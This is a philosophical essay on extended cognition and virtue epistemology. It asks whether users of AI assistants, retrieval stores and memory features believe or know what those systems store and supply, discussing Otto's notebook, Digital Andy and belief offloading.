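Philosophers disagree about how much of the success the person's ability must explain. John Greco, a leading defender of the condition, has held that ability must be the most salient part of the explanation. Duncan Pritchard requires only that it be a significant part. The difference matters when people learn from others, as when a visitor asks a passer-by the way to the station. She ends up with a true belief mainly because the passer-by knows the town. She fails Greco's version of the condition but meets Pritchard's, because choosing whom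 to ask and following the reply took some ability. Nadia also meets Pritchard's version, since she recorded the number correctly and knows which entry to open.

In *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, Palermos uses several examples to work out which reliable processes count as abilities. In one, adapted from Pritchard, Hercules forms beliefs about the weather by tossing a coin, and Zeus changes the weather to match so that Hercules isn't embarrassed. Hercules is always right, but only because Zeus makes his beliefs true, and knowledge requires beliefs to follow the facts.

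Greco describes a man whose brain lesion makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. The process is perfectly reliable and takes place entirely inside his head. But he can't tell where the belief came from, and it fits nothing else he thinks, so a careful person would reject it. Greco also describes a student who picks the correct method for a maths problem on a whim. The method always works on such problems, but she could just as easily have picked a bad one, so she doesn't know that her answer is right. Someone is in a similar position if they happen to ask a chatbot the kind of question it answers well, with no idea that it does.

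The lesion and TrueTemp's thermometer are both inside the skull. So if these verdicts are right, being in the head does not make a process one's own ability, and we need another account of what does.

### Integration as the repair

Greco proposes, as Palermos reports it, assessing the whole person rather than one process at a time. People who are trying to believe the truth have stable habits of trusting some sources and doubting others. Greco calls these habits, taken together, a person's cognitive character. A belief has the standing that knowledge requires when it results from these habits and they are reliable.

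He gives the example of a woman who seems to see a cat asleep on the couch and believes it is there. She then seems to see a mouse dash across the floor, but waits for a better look before believing it. She may have no opinions about how eyesight works, but she shows that she is sensitive to when her eyes are reliable by trusting the steady view and not the fleeting one.

Palermos develops this into an account of epistemic integration. A process is integrated into someone's character when it interacts cooperatively with the rest of their thinking, so that they would notice if it went wrong and respond. The person can then be justified in using the process merely by having no doubts about it, without needing an argument that it is reliable. The process will usually have to be a familiar habit, but Palermos does not strictly require this, because a benevolent hypnotist could in theory give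 someone the right pattern of trust overnight.

In *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard (2018) describes how sight and memory interact. What someone sees brings up memories, and the memories affect where they look next. When sight and memory conflict, the person discounts one of them or pauses the task until there is more evidence. Pritchard thinks that technology can take part in these loops as well as an organ can, and that when it does, it is part of the person's ability rather than an instrument they use.

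Nadia's contact list meets this standard quite well. She would notice if a number had too few digits or if a stranger answered, and she will update the entry when the surgery moves. TrueTemp does not check or update his implant in this way.

So far, this explains how a tool could help to produce knowledge. Palermos makes the bolder claim that the condition for knowledge is the same as the condition for extended cognition. His argument goes roughly as follows:

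1. A reliable process can produce knowledge if and only if it is integrated into the person's cognitive character.
2. It is integrated when it interacts cooperatively with the rest of the person's cognitive system.
3. When a person and a tool continually affect each other, they form a single system. Palermos takes this from dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of how things change together over time. We cannot divide the behaviour of such a pair into separate outputs from one and inputs to the other, and the pair has properties that neither has alone.
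4. The interaction that gives a process its place in the person's character therefore also makes the tool a part of the person's cognitive system.

He finds support in the trust-and-glue conditions, which seem to set the same requirements in other words. Constant use makes consulting the resource a habit. He takes automatic endorsement to mean that the user has not had trouble with the resource in the past.

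Palermos also argues that theorists of knowledge need extended cognition. An untrained person with a working telescope will learn, with practice, to discover truths with it, while a trained astronomer with a broken telescope could discover them only by luck. Palermos infers that the telescope is the main reason the astronomer's beliefs are true, so if knowledge must come from ability, the telescope must be part of that ability.

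This argument proves too much. Even a person with perfect eyesight needs light to read and to learn to read, but a lamp is not part of anyone's eyesight. Wheeler reports that those who think the mind is inside the head compare such outside help to gravity, which a footballer needs to score from a free kick but which is not part of his skill.

The argument from interaction is better, but it suits some tools more than others. Palermos has in mind telescopes, microscopes and devices that let blind people perceive a scene through touch, all of which respond moment by moment to what their users do. He says that using a tool extends cognition only when the user and the tool interact, and a phone left in a coat doesn't meet that condition. His account therefore supports the view that Nadia knows the number when she consults her phone, and perhaps that the phone is then part of how she knows it,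 but it gives little support to the view that she knew the number at breakfast.

Integration also requires that the person be able to notice errors. Someone who dials a wrong phone number finds out within seconds, but someone who accepts a wrong answer about the history of a treaty may never find out. Palermos cites psychological studies suggesting that people start to reason carefully when a mental task stops feeling easy. That cue helps little when a source's mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers. Even a year without doubts shows very little about such a source, and the person fails Palermos's condition because they could not have noticed that anything was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether people can ever be integrated in this way with AI systems they use without paying attention to them.

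### Integration into a mind and integration for knowledge

Carter and Kallestrup think a tool can be part of someone's mind without being able to give that person knowledge, so they reject using a single condition to decide both.

Carter and Kallestrup imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease whose family has surgeons implant a chip, the Memoraid, while he is asleep. The chip stores what he learns and returns it when he needs it. He has never heard of such a device, and using it feels exactly like remembering. Since the chip does the same job as Otto's notebook, it is part of his mind if the notebook is part of Otto's. But Carter and Kallestrup say he doesn't know what the chip supplies, for the same reason TrueTemp doesn't know the temperature. To know it, he would have to realise that the chip was the source, or at least stop believing that the source was something else.

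This verdict is hard to accept. Many people have held false theories about where their memories come from. Aristotle thought the heart was the centre of sensation, but he could still know things by remembering them. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with Carter and Kallestrup's earlier variation on Clark and Chalmers's story of Inga, in which she still remembers things after a silicon chip takes over some of her memory's work. And the man with the Memoraid differs importantly from TrueTemp, who has opinions of a kind that people don't normally have out of nowhere. The man has what seem to be ordinary memories, which he can compare with everything else he believes, and he would notice if one of them clashed with a photograph. By Palermos's standard, he may well know the information the chip supplies.

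Carter and Kallestrup reply that memory, unlike a newly invented chip, is a basic source of knowledge. But it is unclear why being a basic source should depend on what the source is made of or how new it is, especially for anyone who accepts the epistemic parity principle.

A simpler reason to separate the two kinds of integration is that a notebook full of errors could still serve as Otto's memory but could not give him knowledge.

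Carter and Kallestrup propose that integration comes in degrees and depends on a cluster of conditions, none strictly necessary, rather than on a single condition or two fixed lists. Three are from Clark's later list: availability and regular use, automatic endorsement, and easy access. The three they add are that the person accepted the information when it was stored, accepts the device as a source, and accepts it as reliable. The more of these conditions a resource satisfies, the more integrated it is, though some count more than others depending on the job. Earlier acceptance counts heavily for stored beliefs, because people don't normally remember things they never took in, but it is irrelevant to a device that produces new beliefs, such as TrueTemp's thermometer. Accepting the device as reliable matters when the question is about knowledge.

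The table shows how the conditions apply to their examples, with Nadia added for comparison.

| Person | Meets the conditions on Clark's list | Accepted the information earlier | Accepts the device as a source | Accepts it as reliable | Knows the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telo, carrying his phone book everywhere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Each number, once he reads it |
| TrueTemp | Yes | Does not apply | No | No | No |
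| The man with the Memoraid | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nadia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps even before she looks |

The result for Telo answers the worry that extended cognition would make knowledge far too easy to have. His phone book can be part of an ability to learn numbers one by one, without him already knowing them all. The same would be true of someone who uses an AI assistant.

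But if the weights are adjustable, the cluster could fit almost any set of verdicts. Carter and Kallestrup answer that the weights come from the kind of thinking involved. This is convincing for stored beliefs but less so for the reliability condition, which is open to the same objection as their earlier demand that Otto vouch for his notebook. Their treatment of TrueTemp is also strained. They conclude that he doesn't know the temperature because his device is too poorly integrated for him to have dispositional beliefs about it. But in Lehrer's story he does form beliefs about the temperature, and the puzzle was why they weren't knowledge.

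### Exams, credit and Calvisius Sabinus

Ken Aizawa uses an everyday example to argue against moving from trust and glue to knowledge. In NDPR's summary, two students, Opie and Otis, take the same exam. Opie has attended every class and studied hard, and he scores 92. Otis has done no work, but he smuggles in cards with the material copied onto them and also scores 92.

When his teacher confronts him, Otis admits what he did and cites Clark and Chalmers. He says the cards were at hand, he consulted them whenever he needed them, and he believed them without question. He argues that he therefore knew the material before the exam, and that using the cards was no different from using a calculator, which the rules allowed. The teacher fails him anyway because the exam was meant to test certain cognitive capacities that his performance did not involve. Aizawa agrees with her and concludes that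 trust and glue are not enough for knowledge. He also uses the case to doubt that they are enough for extended cognition. He returns to the test of underived content to explain what a cognitive capacity is.

Wheeler replies that Otis doesn't really meet the conditions, because he made the cards for a single occasion and has no history of thinking with them. If he had relied on them for years, a defender of extended cognition could argue that he had memorized the material after all and deserved the mark. Most teachers would find that outrageous, but their objection may have more to do with exams than with knowledge. NDPR's reviewer suggests that education has its own rules for giving credit. An examiner can ban reference books that a working chemist opens every day, and nobody thinks the chemist doesn't know a boiling point she has just looked up. The teacher also wanted to find out whether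 Otis understood the subject, and a student who had memorized the cards by rote would have understood it no better.

Aizawa is still right that trust and glue don't guarantee knowledge, since Otis could have trusted cards full of mistakes just as readily.

Krist Vaesen argues that a person can know something without deserving the credit for it. In his example, as Wheeler retells it, Sissi screens luggage at an airport. Inspectors get bored and stop paying attention, so the airport installs scanners that occasionally display a fake weapon to keep them alert. Sissi then spots a real gun that she would probably have missed with the old machine. Vaesen says that she knows the gun is there, but that the credit belongs to the new machine or to whoever decided to install it, because her own abilities haven't changed.

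In Wheeler's view, if the scanner is part of Sissi's mind, her extended abilities have changed and the credit is hers. If it only supports her, the story shows at most that people can have knowledge without credit when they rely on outside support. He suspects that credit may not be strictly necessary for knowledge, but he regards the story as unusual. Somebody who looks up a fact on a phone typically uses much the same skills as someone who opens and reads a book, and earns credit in the same way. It is also doubtful that Sissi lacks credit. If strong coffee had kept her alert, we would still say she spotted the gun, because recognising it took her training and her eyes.

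Wheeler uses a character from Seneca's letters to explain when an ability counts as a person's own. Calvisius Sabinus was a rich Roman with a poor memory who bought slaves and had each of them learn poetry by heart. At dinner he would ask them for verses, which he often failed to repeat. He believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. Wheeler agrees with Sabinus that people get credit for the abilities they own, but thinks that owning an ability is nothing more than having it functionally integrated with the rest of one's thinking. Sabinus had bought the slaves, but their memories were not integrated with his thinking in this way, so their abilities were not his.

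NDPR's reviewer objects that philosophers were already using integration to decide where the mind ends, so it is unclear what ownership adds. That seems correct, but the story of Sabinus shows how easily people can feel that they know what their servants know, and paying for an AI assistant is the kind of ownership he had.

A different account of credit fits the view that tools provide access to information without knowledge of it. According to NDPR, Ben Kotzee argues that students who use technology deserve credit because they have learned to use it correctly, not because it has become integrated with their thinking. Such learning seems closer to a skill than to knowledge of particular facts. On this account, Nadia would deserve credit for being able to reach her dentist, whether or not she knew the number.

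### Whether a user must be able to give reasons

Greco, Pritchard and Palermos allow that people can know things without being able to say why they trust the source. Internalists about justification disagree. According to accessibilism, the best-known version of internalism, a person can find out by reflection alone what justifies their beliefs. Mentalists, who defend another version, hold that only things in a person's mental life can justify their beliefs.

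Pritchard explains why internalism seems to count against extended knowledge. Suppose that someone uses a phone as fluently as they use their memory. An internalist will still want them to have an independent reason to trust the phone, such as a record of times they checked it and found it correct. If they have such a reason, their knowledge rests on their own judgement of the phone, and the phone is again only an instrument.

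In *Active Externalism and Epistemic Internalism*, Carter and Palermos argue that the two views do not contradict each other. They compare Otto with a man who has just begun to use a notebook. Both have written down that they are seeing the doctor at noon, and neither has checked his notebook yet. Reflection alone seems to tell them equally little about the appointment, so accessibilism implies that they are equally justified. But if the notebook is part of Otto's memory and not of the beginner's, Otto appears to be better justified, and one of the two views would have to be rejected.

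Carter and Palermos object to both halves of this argument. A supporter of extended cognition need not agree that the two men learn equally little by reflection. On that view, Otto is looking into his own mind when he looks in his notebook, and the answer comes to him as immediately as seven times nine does to someone who knows the multiplication tables. The beginner is more like someone who has to work the answer out. And if reflection is limited to what is inside the head, it is no longer clear that Otto is better justified. Both notebooks contain the same words, so the evidence for noon is the same, and neither man has yet used it to support a belief.

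They make a similar case for mentalism. Otto's process of remembering includes the notebook, but this alone does not show that he is in a better-justified state before he looks.

This removes the apparent contradiction, but Carter and Palermos admit that letting reflection take place outside the head changes internalism almost beyond recognition. They think the change gives up only individualism, the assumption that whatever justifies a belief must be inside the believer's body. An internalist could just as reasonably keep that assumption and reject the extended mind. Declan Smithies, whose chapter NDPR also reviews, does this. He thinks he has separate grounds for accessibilism and rejects the extended mind as incompatible with it.

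The dispute matters less for everyday purposes than it seems to. Nadia can easily say why she trusts her contact list, because she typed the number in herself and it worked last time. Reasons matter more when integration is missing. We can trust an old friend's word on a familiar subject without an argument, but with a stranger we look for signs that they know what they are talking about. The stakes matter as well. In a chapter that NDPR summarises, Isaac Record and Boaz Miller examined how people navigate by phone while driving and concluded that users of technology often have a responsibility to check it. That responsibility is in tension with the trust-and-glue conditions, which favour a resource that its user accepts automatically.

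Pritchard thinks that cognitive abilities can extend into technology but that intellectual virtues, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, cannot, even when the tool is well integrated. He imagines a device that prompts its wearer with questions whenever she judges too hastily. However much the device helps her, she is conscientious only if she herself endorses the habit of stopping to think and cares about the truth.

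### AI output as testimony or as an instrument reading

If the user of an AI assistant neither knows its answers beforehand nor is integrated with it, the user can gain knowledge from it only by learning from each answer as it comes. People learn this way from witnesses and instruments, but they rely on different things in each case.

Wheeler applies the witness model to looking something up online. He suggests that when a person uses a phone to consult a reliable source that other people maintain, we can think of what they gain as knowledge from testimony, delivered through technology. This works well for an encyclopaedia article, because somebody wrote it, meant it as true, and could be asked to defend or withdraw it.

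An assistant that composes its own sentences fits the model less well. Its answer has the form of testimony and depends on what many people have written, but it may be a sentence that no person ever asserted. If testimony requires a speaker who takes responsibility for its truth, someone has to fill that role. The company that runs the assistant might, but companies commonly warn users that the answers may be wrong, which is close to refusing responsibility. Whether the assistant itself could be the speaker depends on whether a program can intend to tell the truth and take responsibility for failing to.

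We could define testimony more loosely, as any statement that a hearer can learn from. An AI assistant could then testify, but calling its output testimony would no longer give the user any reason to believe it. The user would still need to know how often such statements are true.

An instrument such as a thermometer can support a belief without any assumption about sincerity, because its reading depends on the temperature in a regular way. A thermometer measures only one quantity, so if it has been right at 10 and 20 degrees, it will probably be right at 15. An AI assistant answers questions on subjects as different as tax law, chemistry and museum opening hours, and its success on one may show little about its reliability on another. A user who treats the assistant as an instrument therefore needs a record of its accuracy on similar questions.

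The two models can also apply to parts of the same answer. Suppose Nadia asks an assistant for her dentist's number, and it quotes the surgery's own website with a link. The surgery is her witness, and the assistant has found the page and copied the number, which she can check by opening the link. If the assistant gives her the number with no source, she has to rely on its track record with phone numbers. If she knows nothing about that record, she is in much the same position as the student who chose her method on a whim. She could confirm the number by calling it, but then she would know it because the receptionist answered.

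## What AI tools store and whether users believe it

When Nadia asks an AI assistant for her dentist's number, the number may come from a note she asked it to keep, a document it looked up, or the language model that writes the reply. Whether she already believed the number before she asked may depend on the source, because she helped write the note but probably had no part in the other two.

Parametric memory is the information held in a model's numerical weights, or parameters. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe how training puts it there. The model receives a sequence of words from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next word. Training adjusts the weights according to how far each prediction was from the actual word, and repeats this until the predictions are accurate enough.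 It never writes down a fact where someone could look it up. When a user asks a question, the model works out a likely continuation piece by piece. When one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, it answered 1802. Google's search page gave 1503, which they count as correct.

A retrieval store is a collection of readable texts outside the model, such as web pages, a company's handbook or a user's emails. Software selects passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model processes before it replies. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the model's weights.

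Like other documents, notes are readable text outside the model, and they affect a reply only if they are in the prompt. They differ in that the assistant writes them, sometimes at the user's request, to carry information from one conversation into later ones.

### How assistants keep notes in 2026

The developers' documentation shows that assistants now write many notes that users didn't ask for. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with "saved memories". ChatGPT wrote these only during a conversation and only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which compiles memories from past chats without any request. A new version began reaching paying users in the United States in June 2026, according to the technology news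 site Thurrott. It relies mainly on dreaming and also revises stored memories. After July, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

*Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions from the user, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for ChatGPT's memory. The software selects what seems relevant to a reply and doesn't search the user's history every time. Users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored, but both the summary and the list of sources that sometimes appears below a reply may be incomplete. Some users can switch back to the older system, which keeps a list of separate notes.

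Anthropic's assistant, Claude, sorts its notes by topic. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves these notes during a conversation, either unprompted or when the user says "remember this". Users can read, edit or delete any topic. Claude will not save some things even on request, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers. On paid plans, it can also search earlier conversations, and each search appears as a step in the chat.

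### Digital Andy

Companies rarely explain in detail how their retrieval works, but Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe every stage of a system they built themselves. They wanted a language model to answer questions about Clark's philosophy without training it further, and they called the result Digital Andy. It works as follows:

1. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, including seven books, and removed footnotes, figures and reference lists. This left almost 980,000 words.
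2. They cut the text into chunks in two different ways. Cutting it by paragraph produced 7,931 chunks with an average length of roughly 120 words, and cutting it by section produced 1,086 chunks of roughly 860 words.
3. A separate model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Chunks with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together.
4. They stored the chunks and their vectors in an online database.
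5. When a user types a question, an app obtains a vector for the question and finds the nearest chunks in the database. It takes 20 chunks if it is searching paragraphs and five if it is searching sections.
6. The app puts these chunks into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction to use the retrieved information. It sends this to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and also tells the model to impersonate Clark.

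They tried 20 questions with retrieval switched on and off. With retrieval off and a standard instruction to be helpful, the model did not recognise Clark's term "wideware", and it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. It answered both questions correctly with retrieval on, and also with retrieval off when it was instructed to impersonate Clark. So the weights must have contained something about his work that the plain question had not brought out.

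Smart and his co-authors then ask whether the database is part of the model's memory in the way that the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto's. Smart had pointed out in his earlier review that discussions of extended cognition nearly always put a human being at the centre, and he wanted to consider machines in that position too. Because the question is whether the model is extended, not its user, an answer for Digital Andy would not settle what the person typing the questions believes.

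One doubt is that the database is partly redundant. Otto presumably has no record of the museum's address in his brain, whereas the model could already answer some questions about Clark. Smart and colleagues don't think redundancy matters in itself. They imagine that Inga can remember the address but uses a notebook as Otto does. They also point out that someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper has used paper, even if they could have done it in their head. Redundancy would be a problem only if the model ignored the retrieved passages, and some of its answers suggest it did not. For example, when they asked about the "Dark Room Problem", a puzzle for the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input, the model mentioned that theory only when retrieval was on.

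They take the other doubt, which they call the agency problem, more seriously. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the app receives the question, searches the database, writes the prompt and displays the reply, while the model only processes what the app sends. The model could just as well be called part of the app's extended processing. They conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system, but in a footnote they attribute this view to Smart as lead author and say that the three of them disagree about how much the agency problem matters.

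Some newer systems avoid the problem by having the model start the search itself, for instance when the probabilities of the words in its draft suggest a poor answer. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets Claude create, change and delete files in a directory, which it checks before starting a task.

The agency problem is less serious for the user. Nadia starts the exchange by asking a question, though the software does the searching. Smart and his co-authors consider a version of Otto's story in which a man called George looks things up for him. They suggest that Otto might still have the beliefs if George responds to his requests or anticipates what he needs. An assistant that fetches Nadia's notes does much the same for her. That she doesn't search for them herself is therefore not a good reason to deny that she believes what they contain.

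### Notes the user asked for and notes the software wrote

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant to remember that a plumber serviced her boiler in March, and then forgets the fact herself. The note exists because she accepted the information, and she relies on the assistant for household matters like this. If Otto has a dispositional belief about the museum, it is hard to deny that Nadia has one about the boiler.

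The weaker part of her case is easy access. Otto finds the page himself. Nadia can do something similar by opening a list of her notes, but if she asks a question instead, she depends on the software to select the right note. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to save anything they always want ChatGPT to keep in mind, because it does not remember every detail of past chats. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI puts ChatGPT's factual recall at 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025. These are the company's own figures, and they describe its memory system in general rather than notes that users asked for. A failure rate of about one in six would still be a serious nuisance to Otto. But it need not rule out belief, since people also fail to recall things they plainly believe, such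 as where they put a spare key. They often succeed on a second attempt, and Nadia would too if she could rephrase her question or open the list.

The past-endorsement condition is harder to apply to notes that the software writes unprompted. If Nadia mentions in passing that she is vegetarian and the software saves this, she meets the condition without having asked for a note, because she accepted the information and the note exists as a result. But suppose she also pastes in her running times, and the software infers and saves that she runs faster in the morning, which she has never noticed. She would believe this if she read it, but she has only a disposition to believe it, even though it is already in a file about her.

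Revised notes are an intermediate case. A traveller who told ChatGPT about a coming trip to Singapore accepted that she was going, and the software later wrote that she went. Brains also make this sort of adjustment without a conscious decision, so the fact that she never approved the new wording isn't enough reason to deny that she believes it. But if she cancelled the trip and told only her family, the revised note would be false and she would reject it on sight, so it can't be one of her beliefs, even though it developed from one. An assistant's notes can also change in other ways while people rely on them.

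### Documents in a retrieval store

Most users of Digital Andy have never read most of the 7,931 paragraphs in its database, so they have no stored beliefs about what those paragraphs contain. They are like Telo, who can look up any number in his phone book but doesn't already have beliefs about them all.

Clark himself is a harder case. He presumably accepted most of what he wrote at the time, and the database contains it because he published it. But some of it is decades old, and he may have changed his mind since. Unless he habitually uses Digital Andy to find out what he thinks, it is better described as an archive of his past views than as part of his memory.

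Other people's documents can also contain things the user has accepted. Nadia reads an email from her son's school with the last day of term, believes it, and forgets the date. Her assistant has access to her inbox and could find the date again. But the email would be there even if she hadn't believed it, just like the scams she recognized and the newsletters she never opened. The email therefore fails the past endorsement condition as Clark and Chalmers state it.

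That seems too strict, because Nadia might deliberately rely on her inbox for dates instead of copying them into a diary. We could instead require only that she accepted the information and counts on finding it there. She could then have a dispositional belief about the last day of term, but none about the contents of an email she never opened. The assistant may not distinguish between the two, so its next reply could just as easily come from an email she has never read.

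Easy access is also less certain than it seems. One of Clark's books mentions his cat, Lolo. When Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy about the cat, it answered correctly if the app searched by paragraph, but if the app searched by section, the reply failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. The sentence about Lolo was in the database both times, but a single vector for a long section tends to blur its details, so the search missed it. Otto can leaf through his notebook to check what it contains, but Digital Andy's user sees only the reply and can't easily tell whether the information was missing or the search failed.

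### An inner faculty that composes answers

Parametric memory clearly fails the past endorsement condition, since users have accepted almost none of the text that shaped the weights. Access depends on how the model is prompted, even though there is no separate store to search and an answer nearly always comes. In the tests of Digital Andy with retrieval off, the same model produced text about a Germanic name or about Clark's character depending on whether it had been told to impersonate Clark. A user who doesn't know how to ask may be unable to get information that is, in some sense, in the model.

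Parametric memory usually fails to hold a user's beliefs because the user plays no part in the learning, not because it lacks readable entries. Nobody could read the museum's address in Inga's brain either, and learning changes the connections there much as training changes a model's weights. Sometimes a person does play a part. Before Digital Andy, other researchers trained a model further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so its weights carried traces of things he had accepted. OpenAI may likewise use personal chats to improve its models if the user leaves a setting on. But an ordinary user's contribution is mixed with the effects of a vast amount of other text, and the user cannot single it out.

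To apply the parity principle, we need a comparable case inside the head. Imagine that Vera has a mental faculty formed from millions of other people's texts, none of which she has read. When someone asks her a question, the faculty composes an answer she has never considered, and it comes to mind as a fluent sentence. The faculty is right as often as the AI model would be, its mistakes sound as fluent as its correct answers, and she knows as much about it as an ordinary user knows about an AI assistant. When someone asks her when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, "1503" comes to mind. Did she already believe yesterday that he painted it in 1503?

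Vera doesn't seem to have believed the date. She was only ready to form the belief, like the man who has never wondered whether a piano would fit in his sink. Anyone who understands even numbers could be said to believe that 4,816 is even without ever having considered it, because they can work it out from what they already believe, but Vera couldn't work out the date from anything else she believes.

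Vera also differs from a well-read person who recalls the date but not where she learned it. That person may have believed it for years, because she once took it in and retained a trace of it. Even when people pick up a belief without noticing, they get the information through their own experience, but Vera never encountered the date.

Parity therefore doesn't support the idea that users already know what is in a model's weights. We wouldn't say that Vera knew the date before it came to mind, even though her faculty is entirely inside her head, so this verdict can't be due to a prejudice against machines or things outside the body.

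Once "1503" comes to mind, Vera believes it, and the epistemic parity principle can apply. If her faculty is almost always right about paintings and she has learned this from long experience, many people would readily say that she knows the date. The principle then implies that the user of a matching AI model also knows it once the answer is on the screen. But if "1802" could easily have come to mind with the same fluency, we would hesitate to say that Vera knows the date, or deny it. In that case the principle doesn't settle whether the user knows, because it gives only a sufficient condition for knowledge. So even in the best case, parity supports knowledge only from the moment the answer appears. Whether users should accept such answers automatically is a separate question that depends on what they can find out about the system.

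Some philosophers would replace the past endorsement condition. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* proposes a transparency-based test for what is mental that gives consciousness a central role. Transparency in use alone would not show that someone has a stored belief. A practised user may stop noticing the assistant, as a practised driver stops noticing the steering wheel. If that were enough for belief, the user would already believe every answer the model could give, which is absurd.

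### Thinking with a tool and forming beliefs from it

An AI model can still be part of someone's thinking while they use it. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark presents generative AI as a continuation of what people have always done. He thinks it is our "basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. This supports extended cognition more directly than extended belief. A woman who plans a speech with an assistant, taking up some of its suggestions and arguing with others, may form a hybrid system with it for an hour, but it doesn't follow that she believed the suggestions before they appeared.

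Heersmink and colleagues classify language models as cognitive artefacts, meaning objects that help people perform mental tasks, such as online calendars and navigation systems. This classification does not extend the boundary of the mind to include them. They think language models stand out because a single program can do many different tasks, including translating, summarising and writing computer code, and because it can do so much of each task itself. A word processor helps someone write an essay, but a language model can produce the whole essay from a short request. This qualifies Clark's view that AI tools continue a long history of people using tools to think, because Otto wrote his own notebook and few earlier tools composed the sentences that their users came to believe.

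Heersmink and his co-authors use the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's term "computational belief" for a belief that someone forms from a model's output. It is a type of instrumental belief, like one formed by reading a thermometer, but a model's user can also ask follow-up questions and challenge the answer. On this account, the belief begins when the user accepts the output, which is consistent with the verdict about Vera.

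A belief that begins in this way may last long after the conversation. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for relying on something external to form, keep up or revise a belief, whether or not one intends to. They distinguish it from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving passwords on a computer, and from delegation, in which a person lets an AI system collect the arguments but decides for herself what to believe. They set out three conditions:

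- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the system's output said or how it framed the matter.
- **Formation:** the person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief persists and continues to guide what the person thinks and does in other situations.

In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. Help with the wording is only cognitive offloading. But the chatbot also calls the partner's behaviour inconsiderate, and the user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them. This belief leads the user to start an argument and affects later decisions about the relationship. Their other example is less convincing. A newcomer to Cambridge shops at an upmarket supermarket because a chatbot recommended it, and gradually becomes identified with a "posh" group. This could be a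 shopping habit with social consequences, and the newcomer may not have taken any particular belief from the chatbot.

Guingrich and colleagues also leave it unclear whether all three conditions are necessary. They say that an interaction counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets all of them, but later allow that uptake and formation may be enough. A person who acts once on a chatbot's claim and then forgets it would have offloaded a belief only if those two conditions are enough. The account is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often belief offloading happens.

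They connect their idea to the extended mind and suggest that parts of a belief can move into the AI system. This fits some cases better than others. When the belief about the partner is fully integrated, the user holds it in their own head and would keep it if the chatbot disappeared. That is nearly the opposite of Otto's situation, because the chatbot helped form the belief but the brain now stores it. Someone who still believes a claim only because the system keeps affirming it is closer to Otto. A man who asks a chatbot every Sunday whether his diet is safe, and would change his mind as soon as the answer changed, might be said to keep his belief in the chatbot. He might also be forming a new belief each week, like the woman who looks up the same bus time every morning. Even if he has a lasting belief, he could meet the three conditions without knowing that his diet is safe, because they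 don't require the belief to be true or the chatbot to be reliable.

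## Arguments about relying on a system one cannot inspect

A man who asks a chatbot every Sunday whether his diet is safe cannot see how it arrives at its answer. Even the engineers who built it could not trace most answers step by step. A system is called opaque when its user cannot inspect or follow the steps that produce its output. One could argue that opacity alone prevents the man from knowing that his diet is safe, even if the answer is correct and the chatbot is nearly always right about diets.

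### Opacity in brains and machines

The parity argument against this view starts from the fact that Inga cannot inspect how her brain stored the museum's address or how it retrieves it. If opacity ruled out knowledge, she would know almost nothing that she remembers. But she does know where the museum is, so opacity alone cannot rule out knowledge, and it would be bioprejudice to count it against a machine but not a brain.

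Artificial parts of the body support the same conclusion. In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark (2015) borrows Fred Adams's example of people who received artificial lenses in cataract surgery. They can trust what they see from the first moment, and they gain knowledge by looking, without any idea why the lenses work.

This argument removes only one reason for denying that the man knows about his diet. To build his counterpart case, we have to keep everything else that bears on knowledge, including what happens when the source is about to go wrong. Memory has an advantage here that doesn't depend on inspection. When Inga half remembers an address, it usually feels half remembered, so she hesitates and checks a map. She has also learned over her life where her memory is unreliable. She may know that she is good with faces and bad with dates, because people have corrected her about dates since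 she was at school. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) objects to the extended mind because of this sort of difference, arguing that biological memory helps to regulate what a person believes in ways that Otto's notebook does not.

We can test how much these signals matter by imagining someone who lacks them. Suppose a brain injury leaves a man unable to tell his memories from things he has made up, because both come to mind with the same clarity. He happens to remember correctly that the museum is on 53rd Street. Most of us would hesitate to say he knows it. His memory is no more opaque than Inga's, so opacity can't explain our hesitation.

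When an AI assistant prints "I'm not certain", the statement comes from the same opaque process as the rest of its output. Inga's feeling of doubt likewise comes from the brain that produces her memories, so this shared origin is not in itself a reason to dismiss the statement. Its usefulness depends on calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which language models mostly stated a confidence of 80% to 100% whether or not they were correct. A user of those models would have learned very little from the stated figure. The research is too old to show how well calibrated current assistants are. Human memory is also imperfectly calibrated, because people are sometimes sure of things that never happened.

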